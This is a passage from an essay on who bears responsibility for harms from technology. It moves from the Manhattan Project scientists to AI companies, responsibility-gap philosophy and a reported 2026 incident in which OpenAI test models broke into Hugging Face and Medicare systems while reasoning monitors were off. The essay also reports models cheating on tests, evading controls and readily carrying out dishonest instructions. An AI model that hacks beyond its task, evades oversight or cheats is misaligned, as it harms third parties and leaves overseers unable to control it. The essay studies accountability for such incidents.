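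The argument is most persuasive when it is about power rather than blame. Voters can remove a president but not a physicist or the head of an AI company. Knowing how a bomb works doesn't help anyone decide how to weigh soldiers' lives against those of people in an enemy city. Suppose an engineer at a missile company opposes her government's lawful policy and secretly sabotages the missiles. People who share her politics may admire her, but they would then have to accept similar defiance from an engineer who wanted a war the government had refused to fight. Unelected technologists who impose their own policy take a power that nobody gave them, even when their policy is better.

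A president's responsibility doesn't remove anyone else's, so experts can't escape blame simply by pointing to him. The argument, if it succeeds, justifies what they did by showing that it was right to leave the decision to him. That seems to require that he actually makes the decision, hears what the experts know, and answers to the public for the result. The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, only partly met these conditions.

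### The scientists who asked for the bomb

The Nuclear Museum's *The Einstein-Szilard Letter* (2017) traces Leo Szilard's fear of a German atomic bomb to the discovery of nuclear fission in Germany, announced in early 1939. Szilard consulted two fellow Hungarians, Edward Teller and Eugene Wigner, and then drafted the letter in which Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt. Roosevelt decided to act, but the scientists had raised the question and told him why it was urgent.

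The same fear brought the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat to the project's laboratory at Los Alamos in early 1944. In an interview for the National Security Archive, he recalled that when he saw how enormous the American effort was, he realised Germany was unlikely to match it. He recalls in *Rotblat Account* that General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, said over dinner in March that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, then America's allies. When Rotblat learned late that year that Germany had abandoned its bomb project, he asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

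Rotblat decided only whether he himself would keep working on the bomb, and his departure had no visible effect on its development. Security officers forbade him to tell colleagues why he was leaving, so his reasons couldn't prompt a debate among them. He later said that many of those who stayed wanted to find out whether their calculations were right, some thought the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. But he thought most scientists had no moral scruples about the work and were content to let others decide how to use it.

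The story may be less simple than Rotblat made it. Wellerstein (2012), in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, reports the view of Rotblat's biographer, Andrew Brown, that the British partly pushed him out. The British were in a dispute with the Americans over foreign scientists, and Rotblat had kept his Polish citizenship. He also kept teaching nuclear physics to people he knew would work on Britain's atomic programme. Even so, his question about his colleagues was fair. Many of them had agreed to build a bomb because Hitler might get one first. They could leave its use to the government and still ask whether to keep building it once that reason was gone.

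### Two answers from the scientists in June 1945

In May 1945 Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, set up an Interim Committee to recommend how to use the atomic bomb. The physicists Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton advised it as its Scientific Panel. According to the Department of Energy's *Debate Over How to Use the Bomb*, Lawrence suggested on 31 May that a demonstration might persuade Japan to surrender. Others feared that the bomb would fail to explode, or that the Japanese would shoot down the plane or move American prisoners into the area. On 6 June Stimson told President Truman that the committee recommended an attack without warning.

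Some scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory wanted a second opinion, and a group chaired by James Franck wrote one. In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) said they didn't presume to speak with authority on national policy. But they knew of a grave danger that almost nobody else was aware of, and thought this gave them a duty to speak. They wrote that earlier scientists could disclaim direct responsibility for the uses of their discoveries, but that nuclear weapons were too dangerous for scientists to do the same.

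Franck's group proposed demonstrating the bomb to representatives of other countries in a desert or on a barren island. If America used it in a surprise attack, they argued, few countries would trust an American proposal to abolish it, and an arms race would follow. They expected other nations to need three or four years to overcome America's lead, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. They asked the highest political leaders to weigh all this rather than leave it to the military. They claimed a right to be heard but not to decide, which is compatible with the division of labour.

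The Scientific Panel disagreed with them on 16 June. In *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons*, Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945) wrote that they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". They added that scientists had "no claim to special competence" in solving the political, social and military problems that atomic power raised.

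These statements are hard to reconcile. Physicists can judge whether a bomb will explode on a barren island, but they can't work out from physics whether the explosion would persuade Japanese ministers to surrender, or which uses are acceptable. The officials had asked for the panel's opinion, so giving one was not improper. But the members were still responsible for their advice after saying that such questions were outside their field. The committee agreed with them on 21 June. It had already favoured a surprise attack, so the panel probably didn't change the result, but it gave the committee's choice the support of four eminent physicists.

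### A petition through the proper channels

Szilard then tried to reach Truman directly. In *A Petition to the President of the United States*, Szilard (1945) called the choice the President's "fateful decision". He asked Truman not to use the bomb unless America had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. Sixty-nine colleagues in Chicago signed the final version, dated 17 July.

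Szilard sent *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945* with an earlier draft of the petition. In it he pointed out that many of his colleagues blamed ordinary Germans for not protesting against their government's crimes. Those Germans would have risked their lives, while the scientists risked only annoying their superiors. He also thought that the public's ignorance of the bomb increased the scientists' responsibility, because nobody else could object to its use. This is a good reply to the claim that unelected experts should keep quiet, since voters can't hold a government to account for a decision they don't know it is making.

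Teller disagreed, writing in *Edward Teller’s Reply to Szilard’s Request* that the accident of having made the bomb shouldn't give scientists "the responsibility of having a voice" in its use. But he also suggested that using it in combat might be the best way to convince people that the next war would be fatal, which is a political opinion. In an interview quoted in the Nuclear Museum's *Leo Szilard’s Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016), he later said that Oppenheimer had talked him out of circulating the petition at Los Alamos, telling him that scientists had no business meddling in politics. If so, Oppenheimer said this only weeks after signing a recommendation to use the bomb. Teller's account may be unreliable, though. Gest, in *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*, cites a historian who found evidence that the two men had agreed all along.

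Gest, who signed a version of the petition at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, traced what happened to it. Szilard's colleagues persuaded him to use official channels, so it went from Compton to Colonel Kenneth Nichols and then to Groves. On 4 July, Groves had written to Churchill's science adviser looking for something to use against Szilard, according to *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945*. Groves's office delivered the petition to Stimson's on 1 August, where an assistant put it in a secret file, and Truman never saw it.

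In a 1946 memorandum, the War Department said that the proper authorities had already settled the question, and that the scientists had had an adequate opportunity to give their views through the Scientific Panel. The department was so treating a panel that had disclaimed political competence as the scientists' political representative. Nichols also gave Groves a misleading account of a poll of Chicago scientists. In the poll, 15% wanted to use the bomb in whatever way was militarily most effective, and 46% wanted a military demonstration in Japan followed by a new chance to surrender. Nichols later combined the two groups and wrote that 61% favoured using the bomb in a military setting. He could have written just as accurately that 72% wanted some kind of demonstration first, in Japan or in America.

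Truman and Stimson did make the decision, and Stimson wrote in 1947 that "the ultimate responsibility for the recommendation to the President rested upon me." To that extent the division of labour worked. It failed where officials stopped the experts' advice from reaching the President, and Groves and Nichols are more responsible for that than Szilard is. The petition would probably have changed nothing, as Szilard himself thought, and Truman later said he had considered and rejected a demonstration. But going through the proper channels doesn't seem to have satisfied Szilard. In a satirical story he wrote years later, the Russians try him as a war criminal, and the prosecutor has the petition struck from the record because Szilard should have known better than to hand it to his superiors.

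### Whether scientists have a special responsibility

In 1947 the Harvard physicist Percy Bridgman, who had taught Oppenheimer, published an argument that scientists have no special responsibility for what society does with their discoveries. He said that nobody expects an iron miner to make sure that an enemy never buys the scrap, and that a scientist who had to guarantee good uses for every discovery would have no time to discover anything. He thought that imposing this duty on unwilling scientists would allow the stupid to exploit the bright.

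Bridgman cared how people used his own work. In 1939 he had announced that he would no longer show his apparatus to citizens of totalitarian states or discuss his experiments with them. He could consistently call this a choice rather than a duty, but it suggests that scientists sometimes have more control over the uses of their work than iron miners do.

The philosopher Heather Douglas replied to Bridgman in 2003, and again in a later book, that scientists have the same duty as everyone else not to be reckless or negligent. Recklessness means knowingly taking an unreasonable risk, and negligence means overlooking a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed. Becoming a scientist would cancel this duty only if knowledge were worth more than anything the research might damage. Douglas judges scientists by what their colleagues could reasonably have foreseen at the time.

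If scientists handed this duty to somebody else, they would lose the freedom that Bridgman wanted to protect, because their overseers would have to understand the research almost as well as they do and have the power to stop it. Some risks would also be very hard for an outsider to notice. In 1942 physicists working on the bomb wondered whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and did the calculations that convinced them it wouldn't. Officials in Washington could hardly have raised or answered that question themselves.

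Bridgman's miner is a reasonable comparison for the German chemists who discovered fission, since they weren't looking for a weapon, but a poor one for the people at Los Alamos, who knew what they were making. Douglas seems right about them, but her reply leaves a great deal to governments. A duty not to be reckless required the physicists to investigate and report the dangers they could foresee, but didn't entitle them to choose the targets.

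### When the government declines to decide

American AI companies have been asking the government to make some decisions for them. On 9 September 2026 OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules. Amodei wants the law to require a longer version of the waiting period that Anthropic has imposed on itself. President Trump has refused to slow development. Axios reported in September that he thought the only guardrail AI needed was a strong, smart president, and later that month he promised never to "stifle" the industry.

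On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding". He said he would name someone to oversee it, and on 4 October he appointed Jay Clayton to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force". By early December the accord had not become law.

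Allowing something is different from taking responsibility for it, though a company could argue that the government made the decision when it considered limits and chose not to impose them. A driver who takes a bend too fast is still at fault if the road has no speed limit. In 1945 officials considered how to use a particular weapon, and Stimson put his name to the recommendation. The accord, by contrast, doesn't require any official to judge whether a particular model is safe enough to release, so the company still has to make that judgement and answer for it.

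Asking for rules also weakens a company's defence that it obeyed the existing ones, because it has said they aren't enough. It may need a law to restrain its competitors, as in the race defence, but it doesn't need one to test its own models properly. A company that signed the accord and then kept its auditors away from the most worrying results would also be breaking a public promise.

### When the company lobbies the government

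Experts have to talk to officials, and there is nothing wrong with arguing for a policy. Szilard lobbied for the bomb in 1939 and against its use in 1945. But AI companies have a lot of money at stake in the decisions they try to influence. In 2023 Time magazine reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to weaken parts of the EU's AI Act while Sam Altman was publicly calling for regulation. In 2024 OpenAI opposed a California bill on the safety of the most powerful models, partly because it thought such rules should come from the federal government. The governor vetoed the bill, and two years later OpenAI was still asking for federal rules.

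OpenAI may be right that one national law would be better than fifty state laws. But a company that helps defeat a rule can't later defend itself by saying it followed all the rules there were. It shares responsibility for the rule's absence, and how much depends on how much influence it had and whether it told officials the truth. Otherwise companies could do what the Scientific Panel did, advising officials that an alternative won't work and then describing the result as somebody else's decision.

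A company that sincerely asks for stricter rules and doesn't get them is in a better position, because it has told the authority what it knows, as Franck's group did. One way to test its sincerity is to see whether it supports specific bills that would cost it money, since favouring regulation in general is easy.

### When the company refuses the government

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon raises the opposite worry, that a company will overrule an elected government. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* explains that the Pentagon wanted Anthropic's model Claude for "all lawful uses", but Anthropic objected to mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. After negotiations failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk on 3 March 2026. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply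 Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the designation lets the government stop its contractors from using Anthropic's products too.

Hegseth relied on two laws, and courts have ruled differently on his use of each. In August a judge in California struck down one designation, finding that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking out. In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two to one. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the court noted that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a potential operation would violate its terms of use. The majority thought it reasonable to fear that a refusal during active operations could lead to deaths. It also held that the law didn't require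 hostile intent, though the dissenting judge thought it did.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

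The Pentagon's position has some force, because nobody elected Anthropic and a commander can't wait for a supplier to approve each operation. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, who complained on 20 November that Anthropic forbids using its software for weapons development and battlefield management. Those limits are much broader than the two in MeriTalk's account. If Michael is right, many military contractors would have trouble using Claude for their ordinary work.

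But a company can refuse to supply something without overruling the government. The engineer who sabotages missiles prevents her government from carrying out its policy. A company that states its limits before it signs a contract leaves the government free to buy another model, just as Rotblat left the Army free to build the bomb without him. Anthropic would come closer to overruling the government if it accepted a contract with vague terms and then withdrew Claude during an operation it disliked. It therefore has a duty to make its limits clear in advance.

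Anthropic's two limits also differ in how much they depend on its expertise. Anthropic is in a good position to judge whether Claude is reliable enough to choose targets without human supervision, and if it believes Claude isn't, supplying Claude for that purpose would be reckless. How much surveillance a country should allow is mainly a question for citizens and their representatives. Anthropic can still refuse to take part in surveillance it considers wrong, as any of its employees could, but building the model doesn't make it a better judge of that question. The promise to stay within the law is less reassuring if legislators wrote the law before a machine could read everybody's messages.

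If Anthropic had accepted "all lawful uses", it would still have shared responsibility for whatever the Pentagon did with Claude, because it would have knowingly contributed. Although it refused, it is still responsible for the uses it did allow. Freedom Bunker cites a CNBC report that the Pentagon used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed.

The government could have ended the dispute by buying a different model. Barring contractors from using Claude may be reasonable where a refusal could endanger soldiers. But using the ban to punish Anthropic for its views would undermine the division of labour, because experts who fear punishment are less likely to tell officials what they know. In October, 17 former national security officials warned the appeals court that the designation could discourage companies from adopting safeguards. The government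 would have a stronger case for forcing Anthropic to supply Claude if no other model could do some essential task, since Anthropic's refusal would then amount to a veto. Congress could openly debate a law requiring the company to supply it, and voters would know whom to hold responsible.

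## Whether autonomous AI leaves nobody responsible

When a fraudster, an army or a government misuses a technology, a person has chosen the harm. In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported that OpenAI's employees neither directed nor oversaw the break-in, and didn't know about it for several days. If the people involved lacked control and knowledge, and it makes no sense to blame a machine, there may be nobody to blame.

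### The argument for a responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias named this problem in 2004. He was concerned with machines that keep adapting to their surroundings, so nobody can fully predict what they will do. In 2007 Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about weapons. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have clearly shown they want to surrender. A pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asked who should stand trial when there is no pilot.

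In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2016) explain why Robert Sparrow thought there was no suitable defendant when an autonomous military aircraft commits a war crime. In his view, the designers aren't responsible because they meant the aircraft to learn from experience, so they could no longer control or predict its behaviour. The commander who sent it is no more to blame than an officer whose subordinate disobeys her. Punishing the aircraft itself would be pointless unless it could suffer. If it could, it would probably be a moral agent whose life mattered, and there would be no moral gain in sending it to war instead of a soldier.

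The general argument has three premises:

1. People deserve blame for a harm only if they could control and foresee it.
2. Nobody can control or foresee what a learning machine will do.
3. The machine can't deserve blame.

If all three are true, then nobody deserves blame when a learning machine does harm. This is worse than a responsibility void, where the group is responsible even if no member is. Sparrow added that the laws of war require someone to be responsible for killings, and concluded that armies should not use these weapons.

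### Releasing a machine is a controlled act

The premise about control is the weakest. People may not control a particular thing that a learning machine does, but they do decide whether to build it, connect it to other systems or let customers use it. A zookeeper who opens a tiger's cage is in control of the door even though he can't control whom the tiger bites. Similarly, a developer that can't predict what its model will do usually knows this and can take it into account before releasing the model.

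The developer also doesn't have to foresee the exact failure to be responsible for it. Rao argues in *Why the Responsibility Gap is Not a Compelling Objection* that the makers of an autonomous weapon can be responsible if it fails in a known way that they hadn't ruled out with enough confidence. Makers of such weapons know, for example, that image-recognition software sometimes mistakes civilians for soldiers. A company that sells the weapon without rigorously testing for this error is like one that sells a missile with a faulty targeting system.

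Sparrow compared autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who act for reasons but aren't mature enough to be fully responsible. Simpson and Müller think this comparison counts against him. The leaders of the Lord's Resistance Army abducted children in central Africa, armed them and led them into massacres, and nobody doubts that the leaders were responsible for the killings. In a less extreme example, a driving instructor lets a learner drive alone, and the fact that the learner is almost competent doesn't excuse the instructor.

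Simpson and Müller accept that responsibility gaps sometimes exist. In 1993 two ten-year-old boys in England murdered a toddler, James Bulger. If the boys' parents could not reasonably have foreseen anything like this, nobody was fully responsible for his death. This case shows that creating something unpredictable isn't enough to deserve blame, since all parents do that. But parents have no reason to expect their child to commit murder, and can't keep the child locked up until they are sure it won't happen. A developer can keep a model locked up while running more tests, and has strong reason to do so if it designed the model to be good at hacking.

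One objection is that the developer is to blame only for taking a risk, not for the resulting harm. But people blame a drunk driver who crashes for the crash as well as the drinking, even though other drunk drivers get home safely. Philosophers disagree about whether luck should affect blame in this way. The problem is just as hard for drunk driving as for learning machines, so it doesn't create a responsibility gap specific to AI.

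### When taking the risk was reasonable

Sometimes people take every reasonable precaution and a machine still does harm. Simpson and Müller compare this to a bridge collapse. Engineers build to a tolerance level, the degree of reliability a system must have, given what it costs, how useful it is and what happens if it fails. An engineer who puts too much sand in the concrete is responsible for the collapse, and so is someone who drives a 7-ton truck across a bridge with a 5-ton limit. But if the bridge falls in a flood that experts expect once in 300 years, there may be nobody to blame, because it would have been wasteful to build a bridge strong enough to survive it.

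Suppose a malaria drug is acceptable if it makes no more than one patient in 1,000 hallucinate. One patient's hallucinations don't show whether the drug meets that standard. Simpson and Müller think that the company selling the drug is still responsible for the hallucinations, because it knew the drug could cause serious harm, but that it may not deserve blame. They call this a "blameworthiness gap" and think autonomous weapons create such gaps.

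Simpson and Müller think the crucial question about autonomous weapons is whether they distribute risk fairly, rather than whether somebody is responsible for every death. The people who benefit from a machine are often not the people it endangers. Simpson and Müller admit that it's hard to say what justifies imposing a risk on people who haven't agreed to it and gain nothing from it, although forbidding all such risks would make modern life impossible. They conclude that governments should regulate these weapons. The same reasoning applies to an AI developer that decides for itself how often its model may fail, because it is choosing a level of risk for strangers and has an obvious interest in setting that level too high.

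Even when nobody deserves blame, somebody may owe the victims an explanation. Kiener argues for this in *AI and Responsibility* with Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. In Kiener's view, the driver is answerable because he caused the death and, like every driver, had a duty to guard against hitting people. The parents may ask him what happened, and he owes them a reply, even if it's only that he was careful and could not have stopped in time. If he shrugged and said the accident had nothing to do with him, he would be treating them with contempt.

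If the lorry drives itself, many people may meet the same two conditions. Some engineers wrote the software that steers it, others tested it in unusual weather, and designers decided how often it should alert the person in the cab. Kiener concludes that AI creates an abundance of responsibility instead of a gap, and that the real difficulty is dealing with so much of it. His view, like the milder version of Floridi's proposal, spreads answerability rather than blame. But if ten people each explain a small part of what happened, the parents may never get the whole story. A company that runs driverless lorries should therefore decide who will give it to them.

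Most philosophers who write about answerability disagree with Kiener about the lorry driver. David Shoemaker, for instance, thinks the driver isn't answerable, because the accident doesn't reflect any judgement he made. Perhaps the driver should be kind to the parents without being responsible for anything. This objection is weaker when a company puts a driverless lorry on the road, because the company did judge that the lorry was safe enough.

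Daniel Tigard went further in his 2021 paper *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*. He argued that moral responsibility is flexible enough to include new kinds of technology, and that people can hold a machine accountable in some sense by correcting it or restricting what it does. He is right that people can respond to harm in ways other than blame. But retraining a model doesn't compensate anyone, and an apology from a chatbot is worth very little to the person it harmed. If this were the only accountability available, most victims would reasonably say there was still a gap.

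### Whether some gaps are welcome

In 2022 John Danaher suggested that people should welcome some responsibility gaps. Some choices are tragic because every option wrongs someone. A doctor with two dying patients and one ventilator may feel guilty for years, however well she chose. Danaher sees an advantage in letting an autonomous machine make the choice, because nobody would have to feel that guilt, as long as people didn't then look for a human to blame.

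His argument is attractive in the doctor's case, although someone still has to decide what the machine should consider when it chooses between patients. It is less attractive when people face a temptation rather than a dilemma, because the relief that spares a conscientious doctor can also make it easier for others to do things they know are wrong.

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, which covers 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants. In the main task, people reported the result of a die roll and earned more money for higher numbers. When they made the reports themselves, about 95% were honest. Others instructed a machine to report for them, in one of several ways. About 75% were honest when they wrote an explicit rule for what the machine should report for each possible roll. When they only set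 a goal somewhere between accuracy and profit, 12% to 16% were honest.

People who set the goal could ask for profit and leave the machine to work out the rest, without ever telling it to lie. Köbis and colleagues also had people write instructions in ordinary language, some for human agents and some for AI models. People did not always ask the models to cheat more than they asked the humans to, but the models complied much more often. In the die-roll task, GPT-4 carried out about 93% of the fully dishonest instructions, compared with about 42% for human agents. Telling the models not to cheat at that specific task reduced their cheating but usually didn't eliminate it.

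These experiments involved small sums of money, and cheating on a die roll does little harm. But they suggest a practical reason to be wary of the responsibility-gap argument. If vague instructions excused people, the best way to get away with a wrong would be to give a machine an ambitious goal and not ask how it would reach it, even though the person chose the goal and decided not to ask.

### The safety driver in Arizona

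When a machine does harm, people often blame whoever was nearest to it. That person can become what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone" even when she was at fault, as happened to the safety driver of the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg.

Rafaela Vasquez was alone behind the wheel of the car on a March night in 2018. Her job was to watch the road and take over if the software made a mistake. America's National Transportation Safety Board found that the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the car hit her, but never identified her as a pedestrian. Uber had not designed it to expect people to cross the road outside a crosswalk. The company had also set the car's built-in emergency braking to be off whenever Uber's software was driving, and had reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one.

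The board found that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and poor supervision of its drivers among the contributing factors. In 2019 a county prosecutor decided there was no basis for charging Uber with a crime. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide, pleaded guilty in 2023 to the lesser crime of endangerment, and received three years of supervised probation.

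Vasquez deserved some blame, since nobody forced her to look away. But it was well known long before 2018 that people who supervise a machine that rarely makes mistakes tend to stop paying attention. A company that removes the other protections and relies on one bored person to catch every error can foresee that this person will eventually miss one. Vasquez's fault doesn't reduce Uber's. The prosecutor's decision doesn't show otherwise, because a company can act badly without committing a provable crime.

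### Where blame goes when the AI can't take it

The Uber case is a single example, so it doesn't show how often people shift blame away from a company. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied this with 199 Americans who acted as jurors. Each read about two of four incidents involving AI, such as a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice and an AI system that deleted a business's files. They divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person using it and the AI system itself. The researchers then told them that an AI system isn't a legal person and can't be at fault, and asked them to divide the fault again without it.

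Of the 190 participants who passed an attention check in both cases, 69 (36%) gave the AI some of the fault at least once. The researchers then looked at where this fault went. In a case about a leaked manuscript, three jurors began with the same division of fault but ended up with very different ones.

| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three jurors, at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
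| Juror A, without the AI | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Juror B, without the AI | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Juror C, without the AI | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

Juror A assigned all of the AI's fault to the deployer. Juror B increased everyone's share in proportion. Juror C increased the victim's and the user's shares and reduced the deployer's, although nobody had learned anything new about what the deployer did.

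In 71 of the 97 verdicts that had blamed the AI (73%), at least some of its fault moved to the victim or the user. This figure counts Juror B's answer as a shift of blame because it compares each verdict with one in which the deployer takes on all of the AI's fault. That is a demanding standard, and Nguyen, Xu and colleagues don't fully commit to it. If proportional increases don't count as shifts, blame moved to the victim or the user in 26 of 95 verdicts (27%).

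The percentages also had to add up to 100, so the experiment forced jurors to use the fixed-sum view. When they removed the AI, somebody's share had to grow. Real juries often have to divide fault this way too, but the result doesn't show that jurors thought the victim had become more blameworthy. Juror C's answer is harder to explain by arithmetic. A victim facing a jury like that could receive less compensation only because a machine caused part of the harm.

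Many critics think that describing AI as if it were a person makes this problem worse. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such language affects people's opinions. The 815 American participants read several pages about AI. For instance, some read that nobody fully understands how AI models "think", while others read that nobody fully understands the mechanisms behind them. Before and after reading, participants ranked the user, the company and the AI by how responsible each was for various harms, and answered other questions about AI.

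The wording made no substantial difference to their answers. A separate group read articles that warned of catastrophe, and their views did change, so the experiment could detect an effect. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues found that people who see more humanlike qualities in the AI they use every day were at most slightly more likely to blame the AI in the accidents. Neither result rules out a gradual effect from years of reading about "rogue" machines. Hou and colleagues used general explanations of AI, and a news report about a specific accident might have a stronger effect. But there isn't much evidence so far that a few humanlike words let companies escape blame.

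### Who was responsible for the Hugging Face break-in

Commentators disagreed about whether to describe the hacking blamed on OpenAI's models as AI going rogue. The Korea Times' *What to know about AI hacking blamed on rogue OpenAI models* (2026) quotes the social scientist Hannes Cools, who thought that describing the AI as acting on its own made OpenAI look less culpable. "It is a human decision to switch off specific safeguards," he said. According to Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objected to the word "rogue" because OpenAI had given the models the task and the access. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* disagrees, arguing that people who deny this was a misaligned AI going rogue are missing the point.

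Both sides can be right, because the models did something that nobody at OpenAI wanted, and OpenAI decided to run them under conditions in which they could do it. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) insist in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* that a model's outputs never reflect any intent of its own, but they don't need this claim to hold OpenAI responsible. If the models were pursuing their own aims, that would be another reason not to leave them unwatched, just as a child soldier's partial autonomy is a reason not to give him a gun.

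Something like this was foreseeable. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) points out that OpenAI and Anthropic had both already reported models trying to cheat on tests or evade controls. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that observers considered the incident the first real example of a loss of control that researchers had long worried about. OpenAI was also testing how good its models were at breaking into computer systems, so it can't have been very surprised that they could do it. It could not have predicted the exact route, because the models used previously unknown flaws in other companies' software. But as Rao argues about weapons, makers don't need to foresee the details of a known kind of failure to be responsible for it.

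OpenAI also had control at several points. It put the models in an isolated environment that it had tested, which counts in its favour. It had a reason to weaken their usual refusals, because a model that refuses to attack anything won't reveal how dangerous it is. But OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) admits that the company wasn't running its monitors of the models' reasoning on these tests, and estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models got into Hugging Face. Monitoring the models would not have spoiled the test, so it's hard to see a justification for leaving the monitors off.

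Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues used OpenAI's own disclosures to reconstruct what its staff knew and did.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | An internal team saw the first warning signs | Took no action to shut anything down |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert | Staff advised that the test could continue |
| 5–7 July | Another alert revealed a serious breach of OpenAI's own systems | Made partial repairs and resumed the tests |
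| 10–13 July | The models broke into Hugging Face | Did not yet know |
| 19–20 July | A further alert led OpenAI to discover its models' role | Began stopping the tests |
| 23–29 July | Some of the models were still running | Shut down the research models, then found a last copy running on 29 July |

OpenAI's best excuse is that the managers who dealt with the breach in early July didn't know what the other team had seen in May. That might excuse the managers, but not the company. As with the letters that the Therac-25's makers sent to hospitals, someone should have made sure that the people deciding whether to continue had heard about the earlier warnings. The decision to resume is the hardest to defend, because by then OpenAI knew that its own systems had been seriously compromised during these tests, and waiting another week or two to find out why would have done it relatively little harm.

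On Simpson and Müller's view, the risk was also unfairly distributed. OpenAI expected to learn something useful from the tests, and the public might have benefited from safer models, but Hugging Face had never agreed to the risk. A company that tests hacking abilities should therefore take more care than it would if only its own computers were at risk.

### What OpenAI accepted, and when

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, before it knew who was behind it. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) publicly acknowledged that its models had done it and promised a thorough review. OpenAI wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first saw the incident mainly as a security problem and only later as one of misalignment, meaning the models had pursued their tasks in ways it didn't intend. In its report of 26 August, OpenAI wrote that some early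 signs should have led to a faster response, and that "this incident should never have occurred."

This was a fuller explanation than companies often give, and OpenAI deserves some credit for it. But most of what outsiders know about its decisions comes from OpenAI itself. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research published an independent report on the models' behaviour, but Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues note that METR said it didn't cover how well OpenAI's safeguards or internal investigation had worked. Outsiders have therefore examined the models' behaviour more closely than the managers' decisions, even though the decisions matter more for judging who was to blame. American investigators, including the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general, may eventually correct this.

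OpenAI was much slower to explain itself in Australia. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* reports that on 18 June one of OpenAI's unreleased models got into non-public statistics belonging to Medicare, the national health insurance system. OpenAI says the model didn't see any personal health records. The company discovered this in August, while looking for other incidents after the Hugging Face break-in, but told the government only on 10 September, in an email to a publicly listed address. On 6 October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney, saying, "We should have handled our responsibilities better."

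Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports Kwon's explanation that the company delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone. This would be a reasonable excuse for a delay of a day or two, but someone whose systems may still be open to intruders needs to know at once, even if the details are uncertain. Kwon accepted this and said OpenAI had learned that it was better to share partial information. The company has since told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its models.

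Whatever one thinks about the break-in, the delay in reporting it leaves no responsibility gap. People at OpenAI knew what had happened and could have told the Australian government sooner, but they chose to wait until September. Kwon agreed that the government might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI hadn't told it. This adds to Kiener's account, in which people who suffer a harm are entitled to ask for an explanation. They can't ask about a harm they don't know about, so a company whose models do unnoticed harm has to tell the victims before they ask.

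## How the law assigns liability for AI harms

People harmed by an AI system usually need money for expenses such as medical bills or to replace lost savings, and the law has to decide who pays. Damages, unlike blame, are a fixed sum, so courts also have to decide who bears the loss if one of the people who owe them can't pay.

### Four ways to make someone pay

The details vary between countries and between American states, but lawyers rely mostly on four rules.

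| Rule | How it could help the retired teacher |
|---|---|
| Negligence | The deployer pays because it carelessly ignored a month of complaints about the fraudster |
| Strict product liability | The developer pays because its model was defective, even if it took every reasonable care |
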